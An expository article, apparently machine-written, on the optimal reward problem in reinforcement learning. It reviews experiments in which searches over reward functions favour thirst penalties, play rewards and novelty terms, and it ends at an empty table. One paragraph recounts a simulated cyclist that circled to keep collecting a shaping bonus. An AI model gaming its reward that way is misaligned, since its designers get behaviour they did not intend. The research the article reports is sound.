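# The optimal reward problem and the evolution of curiosity and danger aversion in reinforcement learners

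## What the optimal reward problem asks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called reward. The agent's designer must supply a reward function, the rule that turns the agent's experience into that number. Designers usually reward only the goal itself, for example by giving one point for winning a game and nothing for anything else. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward function that would make a particular learner score highest on a separate measure of success, such as food eaten or offspring left. That function may well reward things that the separate measure ignores.

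Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, posed the problem with animals in mind. Animals learn from hunger, thirst, pain and, it seems, curiosity, not from a running count of their descendants, which no animal perceives. Standard reinforcement-learning theory takes the reward as given, and Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, still count this among the theory's limitations. If selection produces rewards, though, a researcher can imitate selection on a computer and see whether an appetite for new experience or an aversion to danger emerges.

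### Judging a life and guiding it

One simulated animal in the 2009 paper lives on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it can move one square, eat or drink. Eating fails when the animal is thirsty, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 on every step, so the animal must keep returning to the water to be able to eat. Its state consists of its position, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value function is its learned estimate of how much reward will follow from each state. Its lifetime is the whole run of 75,000 steps.

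The animal learns by a standard method called Q-learning, which keeps one estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After every step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\,\big]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, α sets the size of the correction, and γ, set at 0.99, makes later reward count slightly less than immediate reward. Because of the last term, the square beside the food gains value from the food, the square before that gains value from its neighbour, and eventually the values increase toward the food from anywhere the animal regularly goes. The animal usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one.

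The learning rule works for any reward function r. Fitness, the outside measure, goes up by one for each step on which the animal is not hungry, which amounts to counting meals. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one assigned 1.0 to being fed and thirsty, 0.5 to being fed and not thirsty, −0.01 to being hungry only, and −0.05 to being hungry and thirsty. The 0.04 difference between the last two is a penalty for thirst, although drinking adds nothing to fitness. Every reward function that beat the best meals-only reward, which would be the obvious choice, contained some such penalty. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some reward functions made not being thirsty so attractive that the animals drank at the expense of eating.

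So the number of meals measures how well the agent's life went, and the reward guides its learning. Sorg (2011), in the dissertation *The Optimal Reward Problem*, points out that standard practice uses a single function for both. Sorg's example is a chess program whose designer cares only about winning. A reward that arrives once per game is hard to learn from, so the designer may do better to reward capturing the queen as well. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, call separating the designer's goals from the agent's "breaking the confound".

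The agent's reward can also differ from the designer's true measure by accident. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a designer whose preferences are too complex to specify exactly and an agent that optimises a proxy that only approximates them. In the optimal reward problem, the designer allows the difference deliberately and judges every candidate reward by the true measure. This requires the designer to know the true measure, and Sorg explicitly assumes that designers know their own preferences. If they don't, the search will find the reward that scores best on the wrong measure.

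In philosophy, de Font-Reaulx's *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) places the distinction between reward and what is maximised inside the agent. On this view, innate reward signals inform an animal about a quantity that its mind is actually trying to maximise, much as signals from the retina inform it about distance without being what it sees. The learners in the optimal reward experiments are simpler. They pursue the reward itself, and fitness is external to them.

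### The definition

The 2009 paper gives the definition in words. A year later Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote it as an equation:

$$r_A^{*} = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\,\{F(h)\}$$

A is the learner, with its learning method, memory and settings fixed. $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of reward functions under consideration, and $r_A$ is one of them. E is an environment drawn from a distribution P; for the thirsty animal, the environments differ in which corners hold the food and the water. The angle brackets stand for A living in E with reward $r_A$, and h is the resulting history of everything A observed and did from the first step to the last. The fitness function F assigns a number to each history. The two expectations average that number, first over the chance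 events of a single life and then over environments. The optimal reward $r_A^{*}$ is the reward function in $\mathcal{R}_A$ with the highest average fitness.

The baseline is the fitness-based reward $r_F$, which rewards the agent for exactly what raises fitness, so that the reward summed over a lifetime reproduces the fitness of that lifetime. In practice Singh and colleagues allow a small family of such rewards, each giving one value to events that raise fitness and a lower value to everything else. If the lower value is slightly negative and the agent's estimates start near zero, its estimates for actions it has tried fall below those for untried actions, and so it tries something else. The thirsty animal did very badly when the lower value had to be exactly zero, presumably because it then lacked this push to explore. A fair baseline is therefore the best fitness-based reward when the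 lower value is allowed to vary.

The optimal reward can never score below that baseline, because $\mathcal{R}_A$ must contain the fitness-based rewards and the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any member. This guarantee applies only to average fitness, so the baseline may still do better in a particular environment or lifetime. It also applies only to the true optimum. A search that estimates fitness from a limited sample of lives can select a reward that did well by chance. Experiments can show how large the advantage is and what the optimal reward looks like. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the advantage is zero for an agent with no limits on planning, memory or learning.

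The best reward can look odd, as it did in a second grid world where Sorg varied the length of the agent's life. Worms lie in one corner and fish in another. A worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish 1.0, but to catch a fish the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. An agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, long enough to learn fishing but too short to benefit from it, the best reward strongly favoured eating worms and heavily penalised eating fish, the reverse of the designer's ranking. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward favoured fish and heavily penalised eating worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait. When rewards had to respect the designer's ranking, agents did not switch to fishing until lifetimes reached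 40,000 steps. The same designer should therefore give short-lived and long-lived agents opposite preferences between worms and fish.

*RDA* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, extends the 2009 formulation to designers who state what they want in text or video. It looks for the reward whose learned policy best fits the instruction. That score leaves out what happened during learning, whereas F covers the agent's whole history, including its mistakes. The difference is large for hazards, because a lifetime measure counts every injury during learning against the agent.

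### Two searches, one inside the other

Solving the problem means running one search inside another. The outer search, carried out by evolution or a designer, is over reward functions. To test a candidate, Singh and colleagues draw an environment, give the agent fresh value estimates, let it learn for a full lifetime under the candidate reward and record its fitness. They repeat this in many environments and average the results. The inner search is the agent's own learning during each lifetime. The agent has no access to its fitness, and what it learns is discarded when its life ends, so only the reward function carries over to the next trial.

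The optimal reward problem doesn't specify a method for the outer search. The 2009 experiments used a brute-force search over a grid of possible numbers. They also tested each reward with several learning rates and rates of random action and kept the best result, so the learner was fixed except for those two settings.

The outer search captures regularities that hold across lives, while learning captures those specific to one life. Drinking makes eating possible in every environment the thirsty animal might be born into, so the outer search can build this into the reward. The animal has to learn that the water is in the north-east corner, because this is true for one life only. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that if food tends to turn up in places with certain fixed features, a reward for approaching those features might evolve, but a reward for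 approaching a particular spot would not, unless that spot provided food generation after generation. By this reasoning, an inborn response to a hazard can evolve only if the hazard stays recognisable across lives, and only learning can deal with a hazard whose signs change from one life to the next.

The outer search could also run within a single lifetime rather than over generations. Hamidi and Deacon suggest that something like Darwinian selection may operate among patterns of activity inside one brain, with reward functions among the things selected, but they admit that this mechanism is hypothetical. In the experiments that follow the 2009 design, the reward function stays fixed for an agent's whole life.

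### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

Psychologists call behaviour extrinsically motivated when an animal does it for a specific outcome, such as food, and intrinsically motivated when the animal does it for its own sake. The term "intrinsic" dates from a 1950 paper in which Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work at mechanical puzzles for hours with no reward. This distinction is different from the one between primary and secondary reward. Primary reward is built in from birth, while secondary reward is acquired, as when a sound that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding in itself. According to the psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory, all motivation came from bodily needs or from associations with them, so curiosity would have to be secondary, a habit that animals pick up because exploring has led to meals.

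Singh and colleagues reject the view that curiosity is a secondary reward, citing animal experiments. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with food. Secondary rewards also fade unless the animal keeps meeting them together with the primary reward they predict, but the appeal of exploring does not fade in this way. Curiosity therefore looks like a primary reward, so in a reinforcement learner it belongs in the reward function, while the value function corresponds to secondary reward.

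If extrinsic and intrinsic rewards are both primary, something else has to distinguish them, and the authors conclude that nothing does so sharply. Location doesn't, because an animal's own nervous system generates all its reward signals, including those for food, and curiosity depends on outside objects as much as eating does. The rewards differ in how closely they are tied to reproductive success. Sex is closer to it than childhood play, but both are only predictors of it. Barto describes a continuum along which the causal chain from behaviour to reproduction grows longer and less certain. Rewards near the end most closely tied to fitness are called "extrinsic", and those near the other end are called "intrinsic".

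The thirsty animal example supports the view that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards lie on a continuum, perhaps more strongly than intended. The animal's reward for water is described as extrinsic because thirst is a standard example of a bodily need. But in that world water contributes to fitness only by making food edible, and rewards for things that are useful in this indirect way are elsewhere called intrinsic. However, the continuum view provides no test for whether a reward amounts to curiosity. That depends on what the reward responds to.

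### Bonuses that fade and rewards that last

Designers were adding extra rewards to their agents well before 2009, usually to speed up learning, but these rewards could backfire. In an example Sorg recounts, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist a small bonus for riding toward the goal. It rode in circles, collecting the bonus on every lap, until they also penalised riding away.

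In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and gives a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′. Over a long run, the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs and leave −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent did in between. The bonus therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The cyclist gains a bonus by riding toward the goal but loses it again by riding away. Eric Wiewiora later showed that, for agents that learn values as the thirsty animal does, a potential-based bonus has the same effect as changing the initial value estimates. With experience, those initial estimates are eventually "learned away", as Singh and colleagues put it.

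In the optimal reward problem, an intrinsic reward stays in the reward function for the agent's whole life and can change which policy is best, as the penalty on worms did in Sorg's fishing world. That would be a defect for an agent with enough time and ability to find the best policy. Singh and colleagues reply that lives are often too short to find it, and that some agents cannot perceive or plan well enough to find it however long they live. Preserving the optimum is then of little use, and a lasting change in behaviour may raise fitness.

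An outer search can choose a potential-based shaping bonus when one is best, but Sorg found agents for which none is. Potential-based shaping provably cannot change which policy is best, however badly the designer chooses the potential function Φ. For a reward outside that family, the only evidence is how well it performed in the environments where the search tested it.

### Why evolution would bother with intermediate goods

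Economists had asked the same question about human preferences. If only successful descendants count in evolution, why do people want anything else? Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, answer that people misread their evidence, and that their tastes compensate for these mistakes.

Their model has a single decision. An agent may accept an option, such as a meal that is risky to get, or refuse it. If it accepts, it survives to reproduce with probability p; if it refuses, with probability q. It sees noisy signs of both probabilities and must interpret all of them by one rule, which cannot suit every situation. Call the true advantage of accepting Δ = p − q, and the agent's own estimate of that advantage δ. Success gives a utility of 1. Evolution may also attach a utility y to the act of eating, and the agent then accepts whenever y + δ is above zero. The y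 that maximises fitness satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\{\Delta \mid \delta = -y\} = 0$$

The agent should be undecided exactly when a perfect reader of the same evidence would be. If it already reads borderline cases correctly, the best y is zero, and it does best with a desire for success alone. Otherwise, it does better with an added taste or distaste for the act itself.

A taste therefore measures the agent's error, not the worth of the act. An animal that likes sex, and knows what leads to it, needs no separate liking for courtship. The best taste also depends on how informative the agent's estimates are. Suppose the true advantage, given an estimate of t, averages a + bt, with a and b both positive. Then the best y is a/b, which grows as the estimates become less informative and b shrinks. When they carry almost no information, the agent should feel compelled to act whatever it believes. The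 paper gives the example of blinking, which people can hold off for only a few seconds, and extends the reasoning to fear of dangers that kill before experience can correct a mistaken belief.

The agent in this model decides once and learns nothing afterwards, so the model cannot show how a taste would alter a lifetime of learning. But the same logic applies to agents that learn, and Sorg presents rewards for limited learners as its computational counterpart. A seminar abstract on the same question, SFU's *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, is closer to the two nested searches. In its account, evolutionary history has established that food is good, the individual knows where the food is, and a utility for food lets the individual act on both.

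### What counts as a novelty term or a danger term

Most reward functions in these experiments are sums or tables of numbers, and people can easily read a human emotion into any of them. Two definitions help prevent this.

A novelty term is a part of the reward function that gives more reward for an experience the newer or rarer it is for this agent, or the longer ago the agent last had it. It therefore depends on the agent's history as well as its present surroundings. Singh and colleagues use 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. The value is 0 for an action repeated from the step before and 0.9 for one last taken ten steps ago. If the outer search gives this quantity a positive weight, the reward function it selects contains a novelty term. A fixed reward for handling some type of object may well be an intrinsic reward, but it is not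 a novelty term, because it stays the same however often the agent handles the object. Exploration alone does not show that a novelty term is present, since random actions and initial value estimates that are too high also produce it.

A danger term is a part of the reward function, present from birth, that penalises perceiving or approaching a hazard, where a hazard is something that can lower fitness. The penalty applies before the harm occurs, such as when the agent sees or approaches an animal that bites, so pain at the moment of a bite does not count. The agent must also receive less reward in the presence of the hazard than it would in the same situation without it. Negative reward alone does not meet this test. The thirsty animal received negative reward at almost every moment of its life, although there was no hazard anywhere on its grid. Sorg's penalty on eating fish is not a danger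 term either, because fish are harmless and the penalty guards against wasted time.

Three other mechanisms can make an agent avoid a hazard without any danger term. Learned avoidance is stored in the value function. After feeling pain near a certain place, the agent expects harm there and stays away. Pessimistic starting values are low initial estimates for hazardous states. A reflex, such as pulling back from a hot surface, produces the movement directly and involves no reward. The mechanisms differ in what they do at birth, after many harmless encounters, and in learning.

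| Mechanism | Works on the first encounter | Persists through many harmless encounters | Teaches the agent to avoid what leads to the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger term | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learned avoidance | No | No | Yes |
| Pessimistic starting values | Yes | No | Only until experience overwrites them |
| Reflex | Yes | Yes | No |

An experimenter with access to the agent's internals can check more directly by erasing its value estimates and reflexes, then letting it learn again in a world where the hazard appears but never does harm. Only an agent with a danger term will learn to avoid the hazard.

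Some rewards are borderline cases. Sorg describes agents that lose reward for entering situations they cannot predict well, and likens the effect to anxiety. This penalty is closer to a novelty term with the sign reversed. It is not a danger term, because it would keep an agent out of a room that was confusing but safe.

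## The boxes experiment: a reward for play

The thirsty animal did best with a penalty for thirst because each drink made the next meals possible. In a second experiment on a similar grid, Singh and colleagues tested whether a search over rewards would also favour something closer to play, even when an agent could spend half its life handling objects without getting food from them.

### Two boxes and 54,000 rewards

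The six-by-six grid consists of four rooms, each three squares by three, with gaps in the walls between them. There are boxes in two of the grid's four corners, which makes six layouts possible. The layout stays the same throughout a lifetime but can change in the next. The agent can try to move one square in any of four directions, though moves sometimes fail. It can also open a box or eat.

A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent can eat only during that step. The box is then fully open and the food escapes, as prey would. On each later step, the box closes again with probability 0.1. For another chance to eat, the agent must either wait for that box to close or walk to the other one. Each meal adds one to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step.

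The agent is the same kind of Q-learner as before, and its initial value estimates are random numbers between −0.001 and 0.001. It observes its position, its hunger, whether there is food on its square, and, from anywhere on the grid, the state of both boxes. The reward function depends only on hunger and the state of the boxes. Because it ignores position, the search cannot find a reward function that rewards going to a particular corner, so the agent has to learn where the boxes are.

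Only seven combinations of hunger and box states can occur. For example, the agent can't open two boxes at once, and when it has just eaten, the box beside it must be open. Singh and colleagues assigned each combination a number between −1 and 1, using earlier experience with this world to choose which values to try. This gave 54,000 reward functions. They tested each one on simulated lifetimes and ranked them by the average number of meals.

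The researchers ran the whole search twice, once for each of two conditions. In the "constant" condition, a life lasts 10,000 steps and closed boxes contain food throughout. In the "step" condition, a life lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000. No reward function can raise fitness above zero during that first half, so the first half can only help through what the agent learns. The researchers compare it to a childhood in which an animal can play but has nothing to gain yet.

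### What the search selected

The table lists the best reward function in each condition alongside the best fitness-based one, which can depend only on whether the agent is satiated or hungry.

| State of the agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
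| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The half-open rows show the reward for play. In the constant condition, a hungry agent that opens a box receives 0.1, or 0.2 if the other box is already open, while every other hungry state has a negative reward. In the step condition, opening a box gives −0.01 and anything else the agent can do while hungry gives −0.05, so the agent is still 0.04 better off opening a box. This is the only difference in reward that the agent encounters during the 10,000 steps without food, and it is enough for the agent to learn where the boxes are and how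 to open them.

An agent with the fitness-based reward receives −0.01 on each of those steps. Its value estimates all fall toward −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, so it comes to value a box no more than a bare wall. When food appears, this agent still has to learn that boxes are worth opening. The fitness curves in the 2009 paper by Singh and colleagues fit this account. From step 10,000 onward, agents with the best reward collect food at a nearly constant rate, whereas agents with the fitness-based reward start slowly and speed up.

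A bonus that fades with experience might not have worked here. Singh and colleagues point out that a shaping reward for handling boxes would help only if it lasted until the food arrived. Otherwise, the agent would stop opening boxes before it had ever got food from one.

The authors expected the reward for opening boxes to emerge in both conditions but to be more striking in the step condition. The agent's behaviour probably is more striking there, since it opens empty boxes for half its life. However, the table shows a larger reward for opening a box in the constant condition, both in absolute terms and relative to the reward for a meal. This may be because opening a box in that condition is always one action away from eating, so a large reward for it guides the agent straight to food. The exact sizes may also mean little, because the search tried so few values.

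This reward is for play, not novelty, because it stays the same however often the agent opens a box. The 2009 paper described it as a reward for "exploration and manipulation" and mentioned curiosity. The 2010 paper's heading uses "play and manipulation", which is more accurate. The search could not have selected a novelty term because none of the 54,000 reward functions depended on the agent's history. The second experiment in the 2010 paper, on foraging in corridors, includes such a term.

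### Running between the boxes

The winning rewards also encourage agents to keep both boxes open. In the constant condition, a meal earns a reward of 0.7 if the other box is open and only 0.3 if it is closed, although both meals add the same amount to fitness. An agent that stays at one box therefore gets only 0.3 per meal. While it waits, with one box open and the other closed, it receives −0.05, the lowest reward in its column. Agents with the winning reward learn to run back and forth and eat from both boxes, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stay beside one box, wait for it to close and open it again.

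Singh and colleagues say that they chose the closing probability so that running would beat waiting in most layouts. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the average walk between boxes is shorter than that. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, disagree. They calculate the probability that the nearby box closes before the agent could reach the other one, which they give as 0.684, and conclude that camping at one box is the best policy. (Their formula and distances in fact give about 0.57, which is still more than half.)

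Fitness depends on the number of steps per meal, so neither comparison shows which routine is better. A camping agent needs about 12 steps per meal, two to open the box and eat and ten to wait. The boxes are 5, 7, 10 or 15 steps apart, depending on the layout, and a running agent whose moves never fail needs about 10, 11, 13 or 17 steps per meal at those distances. Running is therefore better in three of the six layouts and worse in the other three, and failed moves make it worse in every layout. Averaged over the layouts, the two routines bring in nearly the same amount of food. The winning reward's advantage probably comes more from how early the agent learns to use the boxes than from the running itself.

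Rewarding open boxes too strongly lowers fitness. Under some of the 54,000 reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time than under the best one, but they did not stop to eat after opening a box. Eating takes a step, and the food is gone one step after the box opens, so an agent that goes straight to the other box gets there sooner but misses the food. As with the penalty for thirst, the reward for open boxes has to be large enough that the agent learns to open them but small enough that it still stops to eat.

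### How much the reward for play added

In both conditions, agents given the best reward ate more meals over a lifetime than agents given the best fitness-based reward, and far more than agents given the best "simple" fitness-based reward, which must be zero when the agent is hungry. Singh and colleagues averaged the results over 200 sampled worlds and describe the differences as highly significant (p < 10⁻⁵).

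Dabney and Barto compared rewards in their own version of the boxes world, over 30 lifetimes of 10,000 steps with food available throughout. They used SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. A simple hand-made reward based on meals produced 11,847 meals, or about 395 per life. The best reward from the exhaustive search produced 13,374, or about 446 per life, an improvement of 13 per cent. So the advantage carried over to a somewhat different learner and was not just luck in the original sample of lives, though it was fairly modest in a world where food was available from the start. They also found a third reward by a gradient method, which produced 13,833 meals, so for this learner at least, the search over 54,000 candidates had missed a better reward.

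### How a penalty can imitate curiosity

Singh and colleagues attribute the large gap between the two kinds of fitness-based reward to the fact that a small negative reward for hunger makes untried actions look better than tried ones, while a reward of exactly zero does not. The same incentive to explore helped the thirsty animal.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, work out the effect in general. If a designer adds a constant b to every reward, the true value of every action changes by the same amount:

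$$Q^{*}_{b}(s,a) = Q^{*}(s,a) + \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

Adding a constant b to every reward leaves the best policy the same, because every action gains or loses equally. But it shifts the true values without shifting the agent's initial estimates. With γ = 0.99 and b = −0.05, the true values fall by 5, so an agent whose estimates start at zero is 5 points more optimistic than it would be without the penalty. A positive constant makes untried actions look poor, so the agent keeps to those it has already tried. In shaping theory, a constant penalty is a potential-based bonus with the same potential in every state, so its effect on behavior fades with experience, whereas the effect of the reward for opening boxes does not.

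A constant penalty can strongly encourage exploration, though only temporarily. In a maze where the only reward lay at the far corner, Sun and colleagues found that a constant penalty greatly sped up Q-learning and worked better than a bonus for rarely tried actions. An agent must try an action once before it can learn that doing so earns a bonus, whereas a constant penalty makes the action look attractive before the agent has tried it.

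This makes the boxes table harder to interpret, because the best reward in the step condition combines a reward for opening boxes with a hunger penalty of −0.05, five times that of the best fitness-based reward. But fitness-based rewards could also have a larger penalty, and the best of them had only −0.01, so a stronger push to explore apparently didn't help an agent rewarded only for meals. The differences between box states must account for the rest of the advantage, either alone or in combination with the stronger push.

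*The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) later found the same effect by applying the optimal reward framework to Q-learners whose reward could include a comparison with an "aspiration level", a fixed number that the agent subtracts from what it receives. Agents that made this comparison had lower rewards, and were in that sense less "happy", but they learned faster, partly because the subtraction encouraged them to explore. They did worse when the aspiration level was too high.

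Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, searched 312,130 reward functions in each of two seven-by-seven worlds that contained food and no hazards. Some of the rewards included a penalty for "pain", which the agent inferred from its own recent rewards. When food was the only other source of reward, the agent had almost no information from which to infer pain, so the penalty was a nearly constant deduction. In the world where the food changed corners, the best agent without the penalty spent 1,587 of its 5,000 steps at the food. The best agent with a "normal" pain model, whose deduction works out to about 0.05 per step, spent 3,102 steps there, and the best with a "chronic" one, at about 0.7 per step, spent 4,143. In the world where the food stayed in place, adding pain to Dubey and colleagues' comparison did not help, with or without a reward for food, as one would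 expect if pain and the comparison served the same function. But when the reward also subtracted what the agent already expected from an action, adding pain slightly increased the time at the food, from 2,291 to 2,311 steps in a life of 2,500.

A search can therefore select something called pain in a world where nothing can hurt the agent, because the penalty makes the agent explore.

### A world without harm

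The boxes experiment could not have produced a danger term in the reward function, because nothing on the grid injures the agent, every life runs to its full length, and fitness can only rise. The worst result of any action is a missed meal or wasted time, so an agent would have gained nothing from caution.

Singh and colleagues were aware of the omission. They remark that the early period of play could in general include events that "risk physical harm", and elsewhere in the paper they credit "appropriately cautious exploration" with survival value, but they did not run that version of the experiment. Their boxes were harmless, so practice in the first half of the agent's life did not reduce its fitness. If some boxes had held an animal that bites, opening them during the first 10,000 steps would have lowered fitness at a time when the agent could not gain any. A reward for opening boxes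 would then have raised fitness overall only if the later benefit of practice outweighed the injuries.

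## Corridor foraging: exploration that makes up for a limited agent

In their second experiment, Singh and colleagues let the reward depend on what the agent had done before, and they put the agent in a world where the food keeps moving.

### A worm that moves

The world is a grid of three rows and three columns. Walls between the rows make each one a corridor with a dead end on the right, so the agent has to go back to the left-hand column to change corridors. A worm lies at one of the three dead ends. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at random at one of the other two. Each worm eaten adds one to fitness, and a life lasts 10,000 steps. The agent perceives only its position, whether it is hungry and whether there is a worm on its square.

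Unlike the boxes, the worm moves after every meal. To search efficiently, the agent would have to remember which dead ends it has checked since it last ate, but it has no such memory.

The learner also differs in that it builds a model of the world instead of using Q-learning. It counts how often each action in each state has led to each outcome and treats those frequencies as probabilities. It assumes an action it has never tried would change nothing. After every step it works out the best plan under its current model, looking as far ahead as necessary, and takes the first action of that plan. It acts at random only to break ties.

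Its reward function has two parts:

$$r(s,a) = \beta_F\,\phi_F(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right)$$

The term φ_F is 1 on the step after a meal and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s. The second part, the recency feature, equals 0 when c = 1, 0.5 when c = 2 and 0.9 when c = 10. The search was over the two weights, but only their signs and ratio matter, because multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's choices.

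The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for recency, so an action last taken ten steps ago gives a reward of 0.89, about six times as much as a meal. Over 200 sampled worlds, agents with this reward ate an average of 408.7 worms in a lifetime, compared with 60.5 for agents that moved at random and 1.09 for agents with the fitness-based reward.

### Stuck on a faulty model

The fitness-based agent usually finds one worm by luck and then starves beside the place where it found it. Suppose the first worm was at the end of the top corridor. The agent's model now records that going there leads to a worm. No worm can appear there again until the agent has eaten one somewhere else, but the model has no way to represent this. When the agent goes back and finds nothing, its estimate of the chance of food there falls, perhaps to a half, then a third, then a quarter, but never reaches zero.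 Singh and colleagues describe the model as hallucinating food. The agent has not found food anywhere else, so any plan that avoids the top corridor has an estimated value of zero, and the agent keeps going back.

An agent that moves at random at least leaves the corridor. An agent with the recency reward does better, because each fruitless visit makes another visit less rewarding for a while, so the corridors it has not visited recently become more attractive. It goes to the end of one corridor and then tries another, much like a depth-first search. Its model still predicts food in the wrong places, but the recency reward outweighs the prediction.

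This exploration has to continue for the agent's whole life, because the worm moves each time the agent eats. A shaping reward could not sustain it, because the reward's influence fades as the agent learns. Richard Sutton had used a similar recency feature in 1990 for an agent that modeled its changing world as fixed.

A search over rewards selected the recency reward, which is a novelty term. But the search set only two numbers. The researchers had already chosen the recency feature because they expected systematic exploration to help, so the search confirmed the sign of the weight and found its size.

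The comparison with 1.09 worms also overstates the winning reward's advantage, because the fitness-based agent never acted at random once it had a preference. Occasional random moves would presumably have got it out of the top corridor sometimes. Random movement is probably the more informative baseline, and the best reward beat it by a factor of almost seven.

### Six kinds of agent

Sorg and colleagues made the general claim that a reward of this kind helps because the agent is limited, and that the type of limitation determines which reward will help. They explained it by comparing six kinds of agent. "Settings" here means everything about the agent except its reward, such as how far ahead it plans and how it represents the world.

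| | Settings the designer happens to prefer | Best settings the designer can afford | Best settings with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based reward | A | B | C |
| Best reward available | D | E | F |

Moving right or down in the table never lowers fitness, because each move only adds to the designer's options. The claim is that in many environments E does strictly better than B, closing part of the gap between B and C. Searching every setting within the agent's limits is impractical, so the experiments compare A with an approximation of D.

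The conjecture that an unlimited agent needs no special reward means that C and F perform equally well. (The paper states it for E and F, but the reasoning concerns C and F, as does the version in Sorg's dissertation.) It is nearly true by definition. An agent is unlimited if its designer can choose any rule for turning a history into an action, so the best rule is available under either reward.

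The claim about limited agents would also be trivial if the reward could be any function. Sorg points out that even an agent that looks only one step ahead will follow a given policy if the reward is 0 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for every other action. The reward function would then contain the whole solution. The experiments are more informative because each reward has only two or three adjustable weights, and most of the features describe the agent's own experience rather than the layout of the world.

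### Planning depth and memory

The first of the five experiments used the same corridors but let the agent see the worm. Sorg and colleagues limited how many steps the agent could plan ahead, varying the limit from 0 to 9. At each planning depth, they searched for the best weights on eating and recency, then measured the food eaten over 200,000 steps.

At depth 0 the agent never uses its reward and moves at random, so no reward can help. At depth 8 or more, it can plan a route to the worm from any square, and the fitness-based reward is optimal. At the depths in between, the worm is often too far away for any plan to reach. An agent with the fitness-based reward then rates all plans as equally worthless and wanders until it happens to come within range, while an agent with the recency reward searches the corridors systematically. The recency reward helped most at intermediate depths, in some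 cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

The second experiment returned to the hidden worm and added an agent without the limitation, one that keeps track of the dead ends it has checked since its last meal and plans accordingly. This agent ate 0.1153 worms per step. The limited agent, with the same weights of 0.147 and 0.989 as before, ate 0.0745. (That is well above the rate in the 10,000-step lives, perhaps because a run of 200,000 steps gives less weight to early learning.)

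The grid is small enough to check the first figure by hand. Neighbouring dead ends are five moves apart and the outer two are six apart, so the best possible search averages 8⅔ steps per worm, including the step spent eating, or 0.1154 worms per step. The unlimited agent therefore forages about as well as any agent could, and the limited agent with the recency reward reaches 65 per cent of that rate. Some of the shortfall is probably because the agent also receives the recency reward for walking into a wall or trying to eat where there is no worm, provided it has not done so lately.

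### Places the agent cannot predict

In two further experiments, the best reward mainly kept the agent away from something. The agent could see the worm and plan any distance ahead, but its model contained a false assumption about one part of the world.

In the "dark room" world, worms appear alternately in the two right-hand corners, and a dark room covers two squares in the middle. Inside the room, the agent can't sense which of the two squares it is in. With the fitness-based reward, the agent keeps entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side.

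Sorg and colleagues gave the search two new features. One measures how badly the agent's model has recently predicted a transition. It averages the errors with their signs before squaring them, so errors due to chance mostly cancel out. To test this, the researchers gave each move a 10% chance of failing. The other is a bonus that shrinks as the agent repeats an action in the same state. Without the bonus, an agent that avoided poorly modelled places would never learn its way around, because a new agent's model is poor everywhere.

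The best weights were 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for the shrinking bonus. The agent took the long way around the dark room, and its intake rose from 0.0138 worms per step to 0.0895.

In the "windy" world, a fan on one square blows away from the worm, and an agent on that square fails to move as intended 95 per cent of the time. The agent's model assumes that its movements don't depend on where the worm is, so with the fitness-based reward it tries to push through the wind. The best reward again sends it the long way around.

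| World | Random movement | Fitness-based reward | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
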